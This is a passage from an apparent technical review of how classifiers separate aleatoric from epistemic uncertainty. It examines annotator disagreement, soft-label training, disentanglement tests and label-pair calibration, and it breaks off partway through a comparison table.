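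The paper goes too far in the other direction when it calls the networks' agreement uninformative about ambiguity. The signal is weak, but on CIFAR-10H the networks split on 22% of the images where annotators disagreed and on 7% of the images where annotators were unanimous.

### Both scores rise on ambiguous faces

Neither of those two scores is meant to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Inoshita and Ueno (2026), in *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift*, tested both parts of the entropy decomposition on FER+. They built an ensemble of five networks from DINOv2, an image model pretrained on unlabelled pictures, and fine-tuned each on one hard label per face. They measured disagreement as one minus the share of votes for the most popular emotion.

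The aleatoric score correlated with disagreement at 0.657 (95% confidence interval 0.637 to 0.677) and the epistemic score at 0.586 (0.562 to 0.609). The gap is in the expected direction and unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small enough that someone looking for ambiguous faces could use either score and get similar results.

Inoshita and Ueno argue that the difference is still useful for deciding what to do with a face. Their system rejects a face if its epistemic score is high. If only the aleatoric score is high, it reports the face as ambiguous, and otherwise it gives the top emotion. They tested the rejection step on a mixture of ordinary and artificially corrupted faces. With the threshold set to reject 70% of the corrupted faces, rejecting by epistemic score kept 18.0% of the ambiguous ordinary faces, compared with 9.8% when rejecting by the top probability of a single network.

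They correctly report this as a 1.8-fold improvement, but rejecting 70% of all faces at random would have done better, keeping 30% of the ambiguous ones. In this test the epistemic score flagged ordinary ambiguous faces more readily than corrupted faces, the reverse of what the system needs. A version that learned its rejection rule from several uncertainty features came closer to the random rule but did not beat it. The epistemic score did better on 176 pictures that showed no face, giving such a picture a higher score than an ordinary face about 75% of the time.

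### Correlations between the entropies themselves

Mendes and colleagues used the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, so their figures aren't directly comparable with the Spearman correlations above. The highest correlations among the six methods were 0.24 on CIFAR-10H, 0.005 on CIFAR-10N and 0.35 on ImageNet-16H, a set of ImageNet pictures with added noise, grouped into 16 broad classes. They found no clear correlation between human and model uncertainty.

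That conclusion seems too strong for two of the three datasets. Their scores measure total uncertainty, which should also be high for images that people find easy but the network has not learned, so even a good score would not match annotator entropy. DEUP, a regret estimator and one of the six methods, reached a correlation of only 0.06 on CIFAR-10H and 0.02 on ImageNet-16H. A low correlation with human disagreement may even be correct for a score meant to estimate the model's own avoidable error.

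The near-zero correlation on CIFAR-10N is harder to interpret. Each picture has only three votes, some of them careless, which would weaken any correlation, but it is a little surprising that the correlation disappears altogether.

### What the training labels teach

Most of the networks so far learned from one hard label per image. How much this hides ambiguity from them depends on where the label comes from. Take a photo that 70% of people call a cat, and let $q$ be the probability that the network gives to "cat". If the label comes from one randomly chosen person, the expected log loss is

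$$-0.7\log q - 0.3\log(1-q),$$

which is lowest at $q = 0.7$. So single labels can teach a network about ambiguity, provided it sees many similar photos and doesn't memorise the label of each one. No individual photo shows any ambiguity, but the labels of similar photos differ. If the label is instead the majority vote, it is always "cat". The loss is $-\log q$, which is lowest at $q = 1$, and the network learns the same thing from this photo as from one that everybody calls a cat.

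A network trained on majority labels can still be uncertain about ambiguous images, because the winner of a close vote is hard to predict. This is probably why the FER+ networks' uncertainty scores correlate with annotator disagreement at all. If so, their uncertainty is mostly epistemic, since each face's winning label is nearly fixed and the network hasn't learned to predict it.

Singh and Pakrashi suggest that the correlation is higher on FER+ than on CIFAR-10H because the FER+ training labels come from majority votes. This seems doubtful, since a majority vote discards the disagreement. A simpler explanation is that the FER+ images differ more in how ambiguous they are. The mean annotator entropy, as a fraction of its maximum, is 0.247 on FER+ and 0.075 on CIFAR-10H, and the correlation can be higher when fewer images are clear.

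The obvious remedy is to train on soft labels, with the annotators' vote shares as the target. Log loss is then lowest when the prediction matches those shares. When Mendes and colleagues added some human soft labels to the training of their ordinary network, its Pearson correlation rose from 0.22 to 0.34 on CIFAR-10H, from about zero to 0.09 on CIFAR-10N and from 0.34 to 0.47 on ImageNet-16H. The gain was less clear on FER+. A single network that Inoshita and Ueno trained on vote shares reached a Spearman correlation of 0.671, slightly above the 0.657 of their five-network ensemble trained on hard labels. A method that gives doubtful faces less weight in training and relabels some of them reached only 0.440.

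Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, a Microsoft study unrelated to the one with eight networks. They kept the internal representations of a large pre-trained model fixed and trained only a small network on top of them, once on vote shares and once on majority labels. For images, they used 1,103 pictures from CIFAR-10H, chosen to balance clear and ambiguous ones more evenly. Training on vote shares instead of majority labels raised the Pearson correlation between the network's entropy and the annotators' from 0.353 to 0.493 on these images. The correlation rose from 0.130 to 0.284 on ChaosNLI, and by 24% on POPQUORN, a collection of texts rated for politeness.

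Accuracy stayed about the same on two of the datasets and improved on ChaosNLI. The predictions also moved closer to the vote shares. Singh and colleagues measured this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which equals the regret under log loss if the annotator distribution is the truth. It fell by 32% on the CIFAR-10H images, 13% on ChaosNLI and 16% on POPQUORN. The paper gives 32% as the average, but its table supports that figure only for CIFAR-10H. A network can lower its KL divergence just by being less confident about everything, so the higher correlations are better evidence that it has learned which images are ambiguous. However, the training and test votes come from the same groups of people, so the network may also have learned those people's habits.

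### Soft labels also correct wrong labels

Collecting new votes can make soft labels look better than they are, because the new votes also correct some wrong original labels. A network trained on the new vote shares may improve because its labels are more often right, whether or not it has learned anything about ambiguity.

Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, relabelled parts of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and Ambiguous-MNIST, in which a program blends two digits into one image and a separate model supplies the label. About six people saw each image and answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each of the ten digits. The most popular label differed from the original for about 3% of the MNIST images and about 33% of the Ambiguous-MNIST images. To separate the effect of these corrections from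 the effect of the vote shares, they compared training on the original labels, on hard labels from the new majority votes, and on soft labels. The difference between the first two shows the effect of the corrections, and the difference between the last two shows what the vote shares add.

On Ambiguous-MNIST, most of the accuracy gain on images without disagreement came from correcting the labels. For the most capable of the three small networks, the new majority labels added 14.8 percentage points on these images, and the soft labels added another 4.0. On images with disagreement, the majority labels and the soft labels each added 4.4 points. On MNIST, where few labels needed correcting, nearly all of the small gain came from the soft labels.

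The divergence from the vote shares shows a larger effect of softness. These are the figures for the same network on images about which people disagreed:

| Training labels | KL divergence, MNIST | KL divergence, Ambiguous-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.21 | 1.61 |
| New majority vote | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| Soft labels | 0.67 | 0.48 |

The corrections account for about a third of the improvement on MNIST and three fifths on Ambiguous-MNIST. Comparing only the first and last rows would make all of the improvement appear to come from soft labels.

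Pavlovic and colleagues also compared the networks' confidence with the share of annotators who answered "unsure" at least once. A negative correlation is expected, because confidence should fall as human doubt rises. On MNIST the Spearman correlation was −0.62 to −0.71 with soft labels and −0.34 to −0.47 with new majority labels. Both sets of labels have the same top class for each image, so wrong labels can't explain this difference. However, "confidence" here means the probability of the correct label, which can be low because of a confident mistake as well as doubt. The networks were small and the pictures simple, and Pavlovic and colleagues warn against assuming that natural photographs or medical images would give similar results.

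### Whether correlated components show failure

Mucsányi and colleagues take the correlation of 0.78 or more between the aleatoric and epistemic parts of the entropy decomposition as evidence that the decomposition fails. They accept that some correlation is unavoidable, because ImageNet has fewer training images like the ambiguous ones than like the clear ones, so the networks have higher epistemic uncertainty about the ambiguous ones. To estimate how much is unavoidable, they replaced the aleatoric estimate with annotator entropy and used the spread of the model's several predictions as the epistemic estimate. The correlation was then at most 0.45 on ImageNet and 0.39 on CIFAR-10. They attribute the much stronger correlation between the decomposition's own estimates to its formulas.

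Paplhám and colleagues object that the true components may be strongly correlated, for instance if a network errs mostly on ambiguous images. A high correlation between the estimates could then accurately reflect the correlation between the true components. They report a correlation of 0.87 between the true components on CIFAR-10H and up to 0.62 on the DCIC datasets.

The two teams agree on the true aleatoric part, which is annotator entropy, and differ on the epistemic part. Paplhám and colleagues use the regret under log loss, which is the KL divergence from the annotator distribution $p$ to the prediction $q$:

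$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y)\log_2\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

Suppose that people split 70/30 between cat and dog, and that all five members of an ensemble give "cat" 99%. The spread is then zero, but the regret is 1.12 bits. Measured by spread, this ambiguous image has no epistemic uncertainty, which lowers the correlation between ambiguity and epistemic uncertainty, whereas measured by regret it has a lot, which raises the correlation. Spread is also only an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, and a poor estimate would correlate weakly with annotator entropy even if the true epistemic uncertainty correlated strongly. The true components could therefore correlate more strongly than the figure of 0.45 suggests.

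Mucsányi and colleagues did measure a distance much like this regret. They use a decomposition with a separate third term, "bias", which under log loss is the KL divergence from the annotator distribution to a kind of average of the model's predictions. It correlates with annotator entropy more strongly than the spread does:

| Quantities compared | Measured by | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
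| Model's aleatoric estimate and its epistemic estimate | Mucsányi and colleagues | 0.78–0.99 | at least 0.93 for 11 of 12 methods |
| Annotator entropy and spread of the predictions | Mucsányi and colleagues | at most 0.45 | at most 0.39 |
| Annotator entropy and "bias" | Mucsányi and colleagues | 0.45–0.52 | above 0.59 |
| Annotator entropy and regret | Paplhám and colleagues | not measured | 0.87 |

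The last two rows compare nearly the same quantities, so the papers disagree less than the values 0.45 and 0.87 suggest. Mucsányi and colleagues call the correlation with bias on CIFAR-10 a fundamental limitation that no choice of estimator could remove.

The figure of 0.87 has its own weakness, because annotator entropy and regret are both calculated from the same votes. Suppose a network is 99.9% sure of "cat" and one of 51 annotators clicks "dog" by mistake. Annotator entropy rises from zero to 0.14 bits and regret from almost zero to 0.06 bits, even though neither the picture nor the network has changed.

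The CIFAR-10H networks learned from one label per image, and a network that is nearly certain about everything will automatically have more regret where people disagree more. On the DCIC datasets, Paplhám and colleagues also trained networks on annotator distributions, which lowered the median correlation between expected loss and regret from 0.95 to 0.76. Expected loss includes the regret, so this comparison differs from the one that gave 0.87, but the drop suggests that such correlations depend on the training labels as well as on the images.

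For CIFAR-10, the correlation between the estimates is weak evidence of failure because it is only a little higher than the correlation Paplhám and colleagues found between the true components. The evidence against the decomposition is stronger on ImageNet, where the bias term correlates with annotator entropy at 0.52 at most, while the two estimates correlate at 0.78 or more. Most of the methods Mucsányi and colleagues tested there also have a score that correlates with bias at 0.8 or more, whereas the best correlation with annotator entropy is 0.46. On ImageNet, the scores seem to follow how far the model is from the annotators' distribution much more closely than how much the annotators disagree.

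## Experiments that change ambiguity or learning on purpose

Networks tend to learn ambiguous photographs less well than clear ones, so an epistemic score that rises on ambiguous images may correctly reflect poorer learning, or it may only be measuring the ambiguity. De Jong, Sabatelli and colleagues (2024) point out in *Measuring Uncertainty Disentanglement Error in Classification* that a correlation between epistemic and aleatoric scores can't distinguish these cases, because it could come from a perfect method or from one that reports total uncertainty as both scores.

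Checking each score only against its own target doesn't help much either. Suppose the true aleatoric and epistemic uncertainties have equal variance across images and are uncorrelated. If a method reports their sum as both scores, each score still correlates with its target at $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$. If the true values correlate at 0.5, that correlation rises to 0.87. An experimenter can detect such a method by changing one kind of uncertainty while holding the other fixed and seeing which scores change.

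### Blended digits

In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) made deliberately ambiguous images using a network that compresses a picture into a short list of numbers and can rebuild a picture from such a list. They mixed the lists for two handwritten digits from MNIST to produce a picture somewhere between the two. An ensemble of digit classifiers then assigned probabilities to each picture, and the researchers drew its labels at random from those probabilities. The training data in their Dirty-MNIST dataset contains equal numbers of these pictures and ordinary digits, which breaks the link between ambiguity and rarity found in natural photographs.

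For inputs the network had not learned, they used pictures of clothing. The entropy of the network's prediction separated ambiguous digits from clear ones, but clothing could get any value. The density score of their method, DDU, separated clothing from digits and gave similar values to ambiguous and clear digits. The density score separated clothing from digits in a network with spectral normalisation, but the two overlapped in two older designs without it. When they trained on more of the dataset, the density rose while the entropy stayed about the same, as theory predicts.

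This experiment was a clear early demonstration that one score can track ambiguity and another unfamiliarity. It was an easy case, though, because clothing looks nothing like digits. The researchers had also used the ensemble's mutual information to filter out junk images, and this probably removed many digits that were both ambiguous and hard to learn.

The ambiguity also reflects the judgments of the classifiers that supplied the labels. These labels often differ from the human majority labels that Pavlovic and colleagues collected. For images people disagreed about, networks trained on the generated labels predicted the generated label 77–88% of the time, but the human majority label only 54–56% of the time. The networks' confidence was almost uncorrelated with human doubt.

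### Cropped photographs

In *Probabilistic Contrastive Learning Recovers the Correct Aleatoric Uncertainty of Ambiguous Inputs*, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Oh (2023) trained a network on CIFAR-10H to estimate its certainty about each image. They then removed information from unseen photographs by cropping them to a random size between 25% and 100% of the original. The network's uncertainty had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the amount cropped, compared with 0.29 for annotator entropy.

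The difference between 0.68 and 0.29 is weak evidence of which kind of ambiguity the network handles better. The crop sizes were spread evenly, whereas stray votes limit any correlation with annotator entropy on CIFAR-10H. Kirchhof and colleagues also chose the stage of training where the correlation with crop size was highest on separate images, so the 0.68 partly reflects that choice.

Nobody relabelled the crops, so the experiment assumes that smaller ones are more ambiguous. That must be true on average, but cutting away some sky doesn't make an image harder to label. A tight crop may also look unfamiliar to the network, in which case the network's uncertainty would be partly epistemic. The same problem affects tests that blur or compress images to make them unfamiliar. De Jong and colleagues rejected such tests because a network may have learned that blurred images are ambiguous.

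### Label noise and the size of the training set

They also rejected annotator votes as a measure of ambiguity. People may disagree about a face because the emotion is unclear or because the clues to it are hard to find, and a network may struggle to learn those clues too. Instead, they changed the training data in two ways and retrained the networks after each change.

The first experiment varied the amount of training data, using 1%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of it. With less data, the epistemic score should rise and the aleatoric score should stay the same on average. The second experiment shuffled the labels of 0% to 100% of the images in steps of ten percentage points, separately in the training and test sets. More shuffling should raise the aleatoric score without changing the epistemic score.

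They averaged each score over the test set and computed its Pearson correlation with the network's error rate across the retrained versions. Write $r_A$ for the aleatoric score's correlation and $r_E$ for the epistemic score's. The disentanglement error is

$$\tfrac14\Big(|r_A^{\text{noise}}-1| + |r_E^{\text{size}}-1| + |r_A^{\text{size}}| + |r_E^{\text{noise}}|\Big),$$

so a perfect method scores 0. For Monte Carlo dropout on CIFAR-10 with the entropy decomposition, the four correlations are 0.93, 0.99, −0.88 and 0.27, which gives an error of about 0.30. Most of that comes from the third correlation. The aleatoric score fell when the networks had less data, although the images were no less ambiguous.

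A likely reason is memorisation. Networks trained too briefly on a small training set gave aleatoric scores that were too high, so the researchers made proportionally more passes over the training set as they removed data. With 1% of the data, they trained on each image a hundred times as often, which may have made the network highly confident in every label. The aleatoric score therefore seems to depend on how long the network trains as well as on the images.

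The table shows the average error over four datasets: CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (the clothing pictures), chemical measurements of wines, and recordings of brain activity. DropConnect switches off random connections instead of whole units, and Flipout adds random changes to the weights, whose size is learned in training. "Gaussian logits" is an alternative to the entropy decomposition. The network predicts a variance for its raw output scores, which counts as aleatoric uncertainty, and the variation of those scores between predictions counts as epistemic uncertainty.

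| Source of the several predictions | Entropy decomposition | Gaussian logits |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.460 | 0.729 |
| DropConnect | 0.459 | 0.564 |
| Flipout | 0.363 | 0.507 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.434 | 0.590 |

A method that reports total uncertainty as both scores would have four correlations of 1 and an error of 0.5, and two scores unrelated to anything would also have an error of 0.5. The entropy decomposition does somewhat better than these baselines, but Gaussian logits do no better than 0.5.

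De Jong and colleagues name deep ensembles with the entropy decomposition as the best method, but Flipout had the lowest average error in their results, and ensembles did not have the lowest error on any of the four datasets. Flipout's lead isn't entirely convincing, because its aleatoric score on CIFAR-10 barely rose when the labels became noisier.

On ImageNet, an ensemble of three networks reached an error of 0.25. The epistemic score's correlation with error was almost exactly what it should be, at 0.97 as the data shrank and about 0.02 as noise increased. Nearly all of the error came from the aleatoric score, which again changed with the amount of data. Because training took so much compute, this test covered only four dataset sizes and four noise levels, with one run of each. With only four points, the near-zero correlation could also come from a score that rises and then falls.

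The starting point of training also affects the error. An ensemble fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 from a single network trained on ImageNet had an error of 0.55, against 0.33 for one trained from scratch. The fine-tuned ensemble's epistemic scores were very small, probably because its members started from the same weights and so their predictions differed little.

A third experiment, which is not included in the formula, tested whether each score was higher for images of a class left out of the training data. The epistemic score should be higher for these images, while the aleatoric score should distinguish them from images of known classes no better than chance. For deep ensembles with the entropy decomposition, each score was higher for an image of the missing class than for an image of a known class about 74% of the time.

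### How shuffled labels differ from human disagreement

The second experiment assumes that label noise leaves the true epistemic uncertainty unchanged, which is only roughly right. Suppose a dataset of cats and dogs contains 25 similar, clear photos of cats. Shuffling 40% of the labels makes about a fifth of them wrong, which raises the standard error of the share of "cat" labels from zero to $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2/25} = 0.08$. This increases the true epistemic uncertainty, so a good epistemic score should rise a little, but the formula penalizes that rise.

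It also ignores the size of the rise. An epistemic score that rises only from 0.010 to 0.012 bits, in step with the error rate, has a correlation of 1 and gets the full penalty. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) avoids this problem in a similar test that replaces 10% to 50% of training labels at random. It divides the percentage increase in the epistemic score by the percentage increase in the aleatoric score, and treats ratios above 0.3 as substantial contamination. If noise triples the aleatoric score and raises the epistemic score by 20%, the ratio is only 0.1.

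A more basic limitation is that shuffling spreads noise evenly across images and classes, while people disagree mostly about particular images and mostly between similar classes. Shuffling is as likely to change the label of a sharp photo of a ship as that of a blurred deer, and it is as likely to relabel the deer as a truck as it is to relabel it as a horse. A score that rises by the same amount on every image would therefore pass the noise test without identifying any ambiguous photos. De Jong and colleagues acknowledge that success on a whole dataset does not guarantee success on individual images.

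### An error that every network shares

To measure how wrong a model is at a particular input, an experimenter has to know the truth there. Jiménez and colleagues therefore generated their data from a known curve, predicting a number instead of a class:

$$y = \sin\!\left(\frac{1}{5(x+0.16)^3}\right) + \varepsilon, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(\varepsilon) = x^4.$$

Their deep ensemble made wrong predictions between $x = 0$ and $x = 0.4$, although its estimated epistemic uncertainty there was low. The curve swings up and down more than seven times in that range, which contains fewer than a fifth of the training points.

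Networks can be wrong without disagreeing. Suppose the true value at some input is 2, and three networks trained on the same data predict 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 because all three have smoothed away the same sharp peak. Their variance is 0.007, but their average squared error is 1.007. Disagreement measures only how far the networks lie from their own average, so it doesn't reveal an error in that average. Adding more networks that smooth the peak in the same way would not change this. The error that the variance misses ends up in the aleatoric estimate, here as a noise variance of about 1.

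Deep ensembles also leave out the effect of which training data happened to be collected. Suppose the same three networks, trained on a second dataset from the same process, predict 1.3, 1.4 and 1.5. Over both datasets, the average squared error is

$$0.687 \;\approx\; \underbrace{0.64}_{\text{shared error}} + \underbrace{0.04}_{\text{choice of training data}} + \underbrace{0.007}_{\text{random start}}.$$

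An ensemble trained on one dataset can estimate only the last term, about 1% of the total.

Jiménez and colleagues measured the last two parts by drawing 20 datasets from their curve and training 10 networks with different random starts on each. An ordinary ensemble of ten captured only the variation due to the random start, so it underestimated the full variance. The other methods they tested also underestimated it, including ensembles that train each member on a different random resample of the data. They saw the same pattern on a real dataset, which they split into separate parts to use as fresh samples. Even the full variance leaves out the shared error, so they recommend treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds.

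The argument also applies to classification, because expected log loss and Brier loss split in a similar way. But the size of the shared part is specific to this curve, which was chosen because it is hard to learn. The shared part may be larger or smaller for a photograph classifier.

### Real inputs with generated targets

Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, object that retraining on fresh datasets measures something slightly different, because it averages over data that might have been collected, whereas a user has one particular dataset with its own gaps. Distance from the truth also has a weakness as a measure, since a model can be right by luck in a region where it had no training data.

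One study kept the inputs of 13 real tabular datasets and generated the targets from known random processes. Because the researchers knew these processes, they could work out which functions were still plausible given the training data. They defined true epistemic uncertainty as the variance of those functions plus the squared distance between the model's prediction and the functions' average. The squared distance includes errors that all members of an ensemble share.

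Across 17 methods, the epistemic scores had rank correlations between 0.16 and 0.69 with this target. The aleatoric scores did better, at 0.42 to 0.86. Every method's epistemic score correlated more strongly with the variance alone than with the full target. This result supports the claim about shared error, and it comes from much more varied data. A version of SNGP and another method based on Gaussian processes did best on both kinds of uncertainty.

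The known answers also show how strongly the two scores should correlate. The correlation between the true variance and the true noise was 0.42 on average, and between a deep ensemble's two scores it was 0.36. By that standard, the ensemble's scores were not too strongly correlated, although their correlation should have been lower if the target includes the model's own error. Scores with a low correlation were not reliably accurate.

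Methods ranked higher when the process that generated the targets resembled their own assumptions, although the best and worst stayed the same for all three families of process. These are still tables of numbers, and a ranking from generated data need not hold for photographs. Kirchhof and colleagues compared three ways of training their network, first in a simulation with known uncertainty and then on CIFAR-10H:

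| Training method | Simulation | Crop size | Annotator entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected likelihood kernel | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| MCInfoNCE (their own) | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.29 |
| Hedged instance embeddings | −0.02 | 0.69 | 0.28 |

The winner of the simulation came last on photographs, and the method that had failed in the simulation did as well as any.

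## Why two labels per input can separate the causes and one cannot

Experimenters who generate their own labels know the true probabilities, but nobody knows them for a real X-ray. A second label for each input partly makes up for this. Ahdritz and colleagues explain why with their model that reads X-rays. Suppose the model predicts, for every scan in a large group, a 50% chance that the bone needs a cast. In an ambiguous group, each doctor is as likely to say "cast" as "no cast" for every scan. In a mixed group, half the scans clearly show a bone that needs a cast and half clearly show one that doesn't, but the model can't tell them apart.

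With one label per scan, about half of the labels are "cast" in either group, however many scans one collects.

Now let a second doctor label each scan without knowing the first answer. With 1 for "cast" and 0 for "no cast", the two groups give different pairs:

| Labels from two doctors | Ambiguous group | Mixed group |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 25% | 50% |
| 01 | 25% | never |
| 10 | 25% | never |
| 11 | 25% | 50% |

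One pair of labels is weak evidence, since two doctors agree on an ambiguous scan half the time. But if a group of scans is ambiguous, the chance that the two doctors agree on all ten scans drawn from it is only 1 in 1,024.

### Calibration over groups of inputs

Johnson and colleagues define calibration over groups of inputs that the model treats alike. Write $\Phi(x)$ for the group that contains input $x$. The model is calibrated if its prediction equals the average true probability in the group:

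$$\hat p(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,p(y \mid X) \;\big|\; \Phi(X) = \Phi(x)\,\big].$$

The usual definition of calibration puts all inputs with the same prediction into one group. Using finer groups makes no difference, because merging groups with the same average doesn't change the average. The groups can also be very coarse. If 30% of all scans need a cast, a model that predicts 30% for every scan is calibrated, although it has learned nothing about individual scans.

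Second-order calibration also requires the model to output a variance, which must equal the actual variance of the true probabilities among inputs in the same group. In the ambiguous group, every true probability is 0.5, so the correct variance is 0. In the mixed group, half the true probabilities are 0 and half are 1, so the correct variance is 0.25. Because the prediction is the group's average, this variance is also the average squared difference between the prediction and the true probability, which is the average regret under the Brier loss. With more than two classes, the model outputs a covariance matrix, which also records how the true probabilities of different classes vary together.

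### How pairs reveal the variance

Nobody can calculate this variance directly, because datasets contain labels, not true probabilities. But Johnson and colleagues prove that if a model's predictions of label pairs are calibrated, the average and variance derived from them are second-order calibrated. The converse also holds, since every second-order calibrated model corresponds to exactly one calibrated predictor of pairs.

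The proof is short for two classes. Let $p$ be the true probability of label 1 for a random input in the group, and let $\mu$ be the average of $p$. For any one input the two labels are independent, so both are 1 with probability $p^2$. Over the whole group, the chance of two 1s is therefore the average of $p^2$, and the covariance of the labels is

$$\operatorname{Cov}(Y_1, Y_2) = P(1,1) - P(Y_1{=}1)\,P(Y_2{=}1) = \mathbb{E}[p^2] - \mu^2 = \operatorname{Var}(p).$$

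An input's two labels are correlated within the group only because the group's inputs differ in ways that the model does not distinguish. If the probability of a 1 has average $\mu$ and variance $v$ across these inputs, those two values determine the probability of every pair of labels. Two 1s have probability $\mu^2 + v$, two 0s have probability $(1-\mu)^2 + v$, and each ordered mixed pair has probability $\mu(1-\mu) - v$.

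In a group where half of the inputs have a true probability of 0.9 and half have 0.1, the average is 0.5, and the chance that an input's two labels are both 1 is $(0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41$. The covariance is $0.41 - 0.25 = 0.16$. This equals the variance of the true probabilities, because each one lies 0.4 from the average and $0.4^2 = 0.16$.

The rest of the uncertainty is aleatoric. Even someone who knew that an input had a true probability of 0.9 could not predict its label exactly, and the label's variance would be $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$. It is the same for an input with a probability of 0.1. The two parts add up to the variance of a single label from the group:

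$$\underbrace{\mu(1-\mu)}_{\text{total: } 0.25} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}_{\text{aleatoric: } 0.09} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(p)}_{\text{epistemic: } 0.16}.$$

This has the same structure as the entropy decomposition, with variance in place of entropy. The aleatoric part is half the rate at which the two labels disagree, here 18%. The average ambiguity of a group therefore doesn't depend on the model's prediction, and anyone with enough pairs of labels can estimate it by counting disagreements.

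### Predicting one label after seeing the other

The same variance appears in how much one label helps to predict the other. In the worked example, the prediction for the second label starts at 0.5. If the first label turns out to be 1, the input is probably one of those with a true probability of 0.9. The chance of that rises from 0.5 to 0.9, so the prediction for the second label becomes $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$. Multiplying the rise by the original prediction gives the variance:

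$$0.5 \times (0.82 - 0.5) = 0.16.$$

In general, $P(1,1) = \mu \cdot P(Y_2{=}1 \mid Y_1{=}1)$, so subtracting $\mu^2$ leaves $\mu$ times the rise in the predicted probability that the second label is 1 after seeing that the first is 1. That probability would stay at 0.5 for the ambiguous scans and jump to 1 for the mixed ones.

Johnson and colleagues compare this to cheating on an exam, where looking at someone else's paper helps a student who doesn't know the answer but not an expert. Their method trains a network to predict pairs of labels, then measures how much the probability it assigns to a label rises when it is given that label as the first of the pair.

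For two classes, the network needs only two outputs, the average $\mu$ and the correlation $\rho$ between the labels. The variance is then $\rho\,\mu(1-\mu)$, so $\rho$ is the epistemic share of the total uncertainty. In the example, $\rho$ is $0.16/0.25 = 64\%$. With ten classes, the network outputs a table of 100 probabilities, one for each ordered pair of labels. It trains on log loss as usual, with the pair as the target. This pushes the network towards calibration, but it may not become fully calibrated. One sign of this is that the predicted probability of a label falls, say from 0.5 to 0.45, after the network is given a matching label. That would imply an impossible variance of −0.025.

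Pairs of labels can also reveal an error that all members of an ensemble share. If ten networks all predict 0.5 for every input in the example, the covariance of the labels is still 0.16, because it doesn't depend on whether the networks agree.

### A confidence interval for the true probability

A second-order calibrated model can put limits on the true probabilities. Chebyshev's inequality limits how often a quantity can lie far from its average, given its variance. For any share $\beta$ between 0 and 1, at least $1 - \beta$ of the inputs in a group have a true probability within

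$$\hat p \pm \sqrt{\hat v / \beta}.$$

Suppose a model predicts 0.5 with a variance of 0.0004 (a standard deviation of 0.02). Then at least 95% of the inputs with that output have a true probability between 0.41 and 0.59, so a doctor can treat these scans as ambiguous. In the worked example, the variance is 0.16 and the formula gives $0.5 \pm 1.79$, which excludes nothing. A 95% interval around a prediction of 0.5 excludes some probabilities only if the variance is below 0.0125. The interval can therefore confirm that a model's predictions are close to the true probabilities, but when they aren't, it gives little idea of what the true probabilities are.

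Johnson and colleagues also derive an upper limit on how often a predicted label is impossible, meaning that its true probability is zero. The share of such inputs is at most $1 - \mu / P(Y_2{=}1 \mid Y_1{=}1)$. For the mixed scans the limit is $1 - 0.5/1 = 50\%$, which equals the share on which no doctor would say "cast". For the worked example it is 39%, although no input there has a true probability of zero. The limit equals the true share only when all the nonzero probabilities in a group are the same.

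These results assume that the model is calibrated on pairs, which real networks are only approximately. Johnson and colleagues therefore give a second interval for two-class problems that works for any model, however badly calibrated. It needs a separate set of inputs with two labels each, and rests on a simple fact about a prediction $q$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y_1 - q)(Y_2 - q) \,\big|\, x\big] = (p - q)^2.$$

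Each factor has an expected value of $p - q$, and because the labels are independent, the expected value of their product is $(p-q)^2$. With one label, the expected value of $(Y-q)^2$ is $(p-q)^2 + p(1-p)$, which adds the ambiguity of the input to the model's squared error.

Suppose a badly calibrated model predicts 0.7 for every input in the worked example. The product is 0.09 when both labels are 1, −0.21 when they differ and 0.49 when both are 0. These cases make up 41%, 18% and 41% of the pairs, so the average product is 0.20. The true squared distances are $0.2^2 = 0.04$ for half of the inputs and $0.6^2 = 0.36$ for the other half, which also average 0.20. So we can use pairs of labels to measure a model's average Brier regret without knowing any input's true probability.

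To get an interval, the method divides each product by the variance the model reported for that input and averages the results. An average of 4 means the reported variances should be about four times as large, so the intervals must be twice as wide. To allow for chance, the method uses an upper confidence limit for this factor. It also sets a minimum for the reported variances to avoid dividing by numbers close to zero.

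This approach needs a large number of pairs. With a million pairs and a minimum variance of 0.0004, the simplest way to compute the limit gives a factor of about 7, even if every reported variance is right. A 95% interval then extends at least 0.24 on each side of the prediction. Johnson and colleagues got considerably tighter limits with a more elaborate method.

### Why the interval escapes an impossibility result

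Such an interval might seem to contradict a theorem that Barber proved in 2020, which Johnson and colleagues discuss. The theorem is about confidence intervals for $p(1 \mid x)$ computed from one label per input, without assumptions about the true probabilities. Any such interval that contains the true probability 95% of the time must also contain a freshly drawn label, 0 or 1, 95% of the time. If every scan is equally likely to be labeled 0 or 1, an interval that contains only one of the two labels misses the fresh label half the time. So at least 90% of the intervals must run from 0 to 1.

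In the X-ray example, ambiguous and mixed scans produce the same single labels, so a method that uses only those labels must give the same intervals for both. Correct intervals for the mixed scans have to include 0 or 1, and the method cannot determine which scans need 0 and which need 1. The theorem does not apply to pairs of labels because it assumes one label per input.

Two labels per input still leave some groups indistinguishable. Barber's theorem suggests that one label per input reveals only the average of the true probabilities $p$ in a group. Two labels also reveal the variance. Johnson and colleagues conjecture that, without further assumptions, $k$ labels reveal only the first $k$ moments, which are the averages of $p, p^2, \dots, p^k$.

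### What more labels add

The table below compares the worked example with a group in which 32% of inputs are clear positives, 32% are clear negatives and 36% are true 50/50 cases.

| | True probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 | True probabilities 0, 0.5 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
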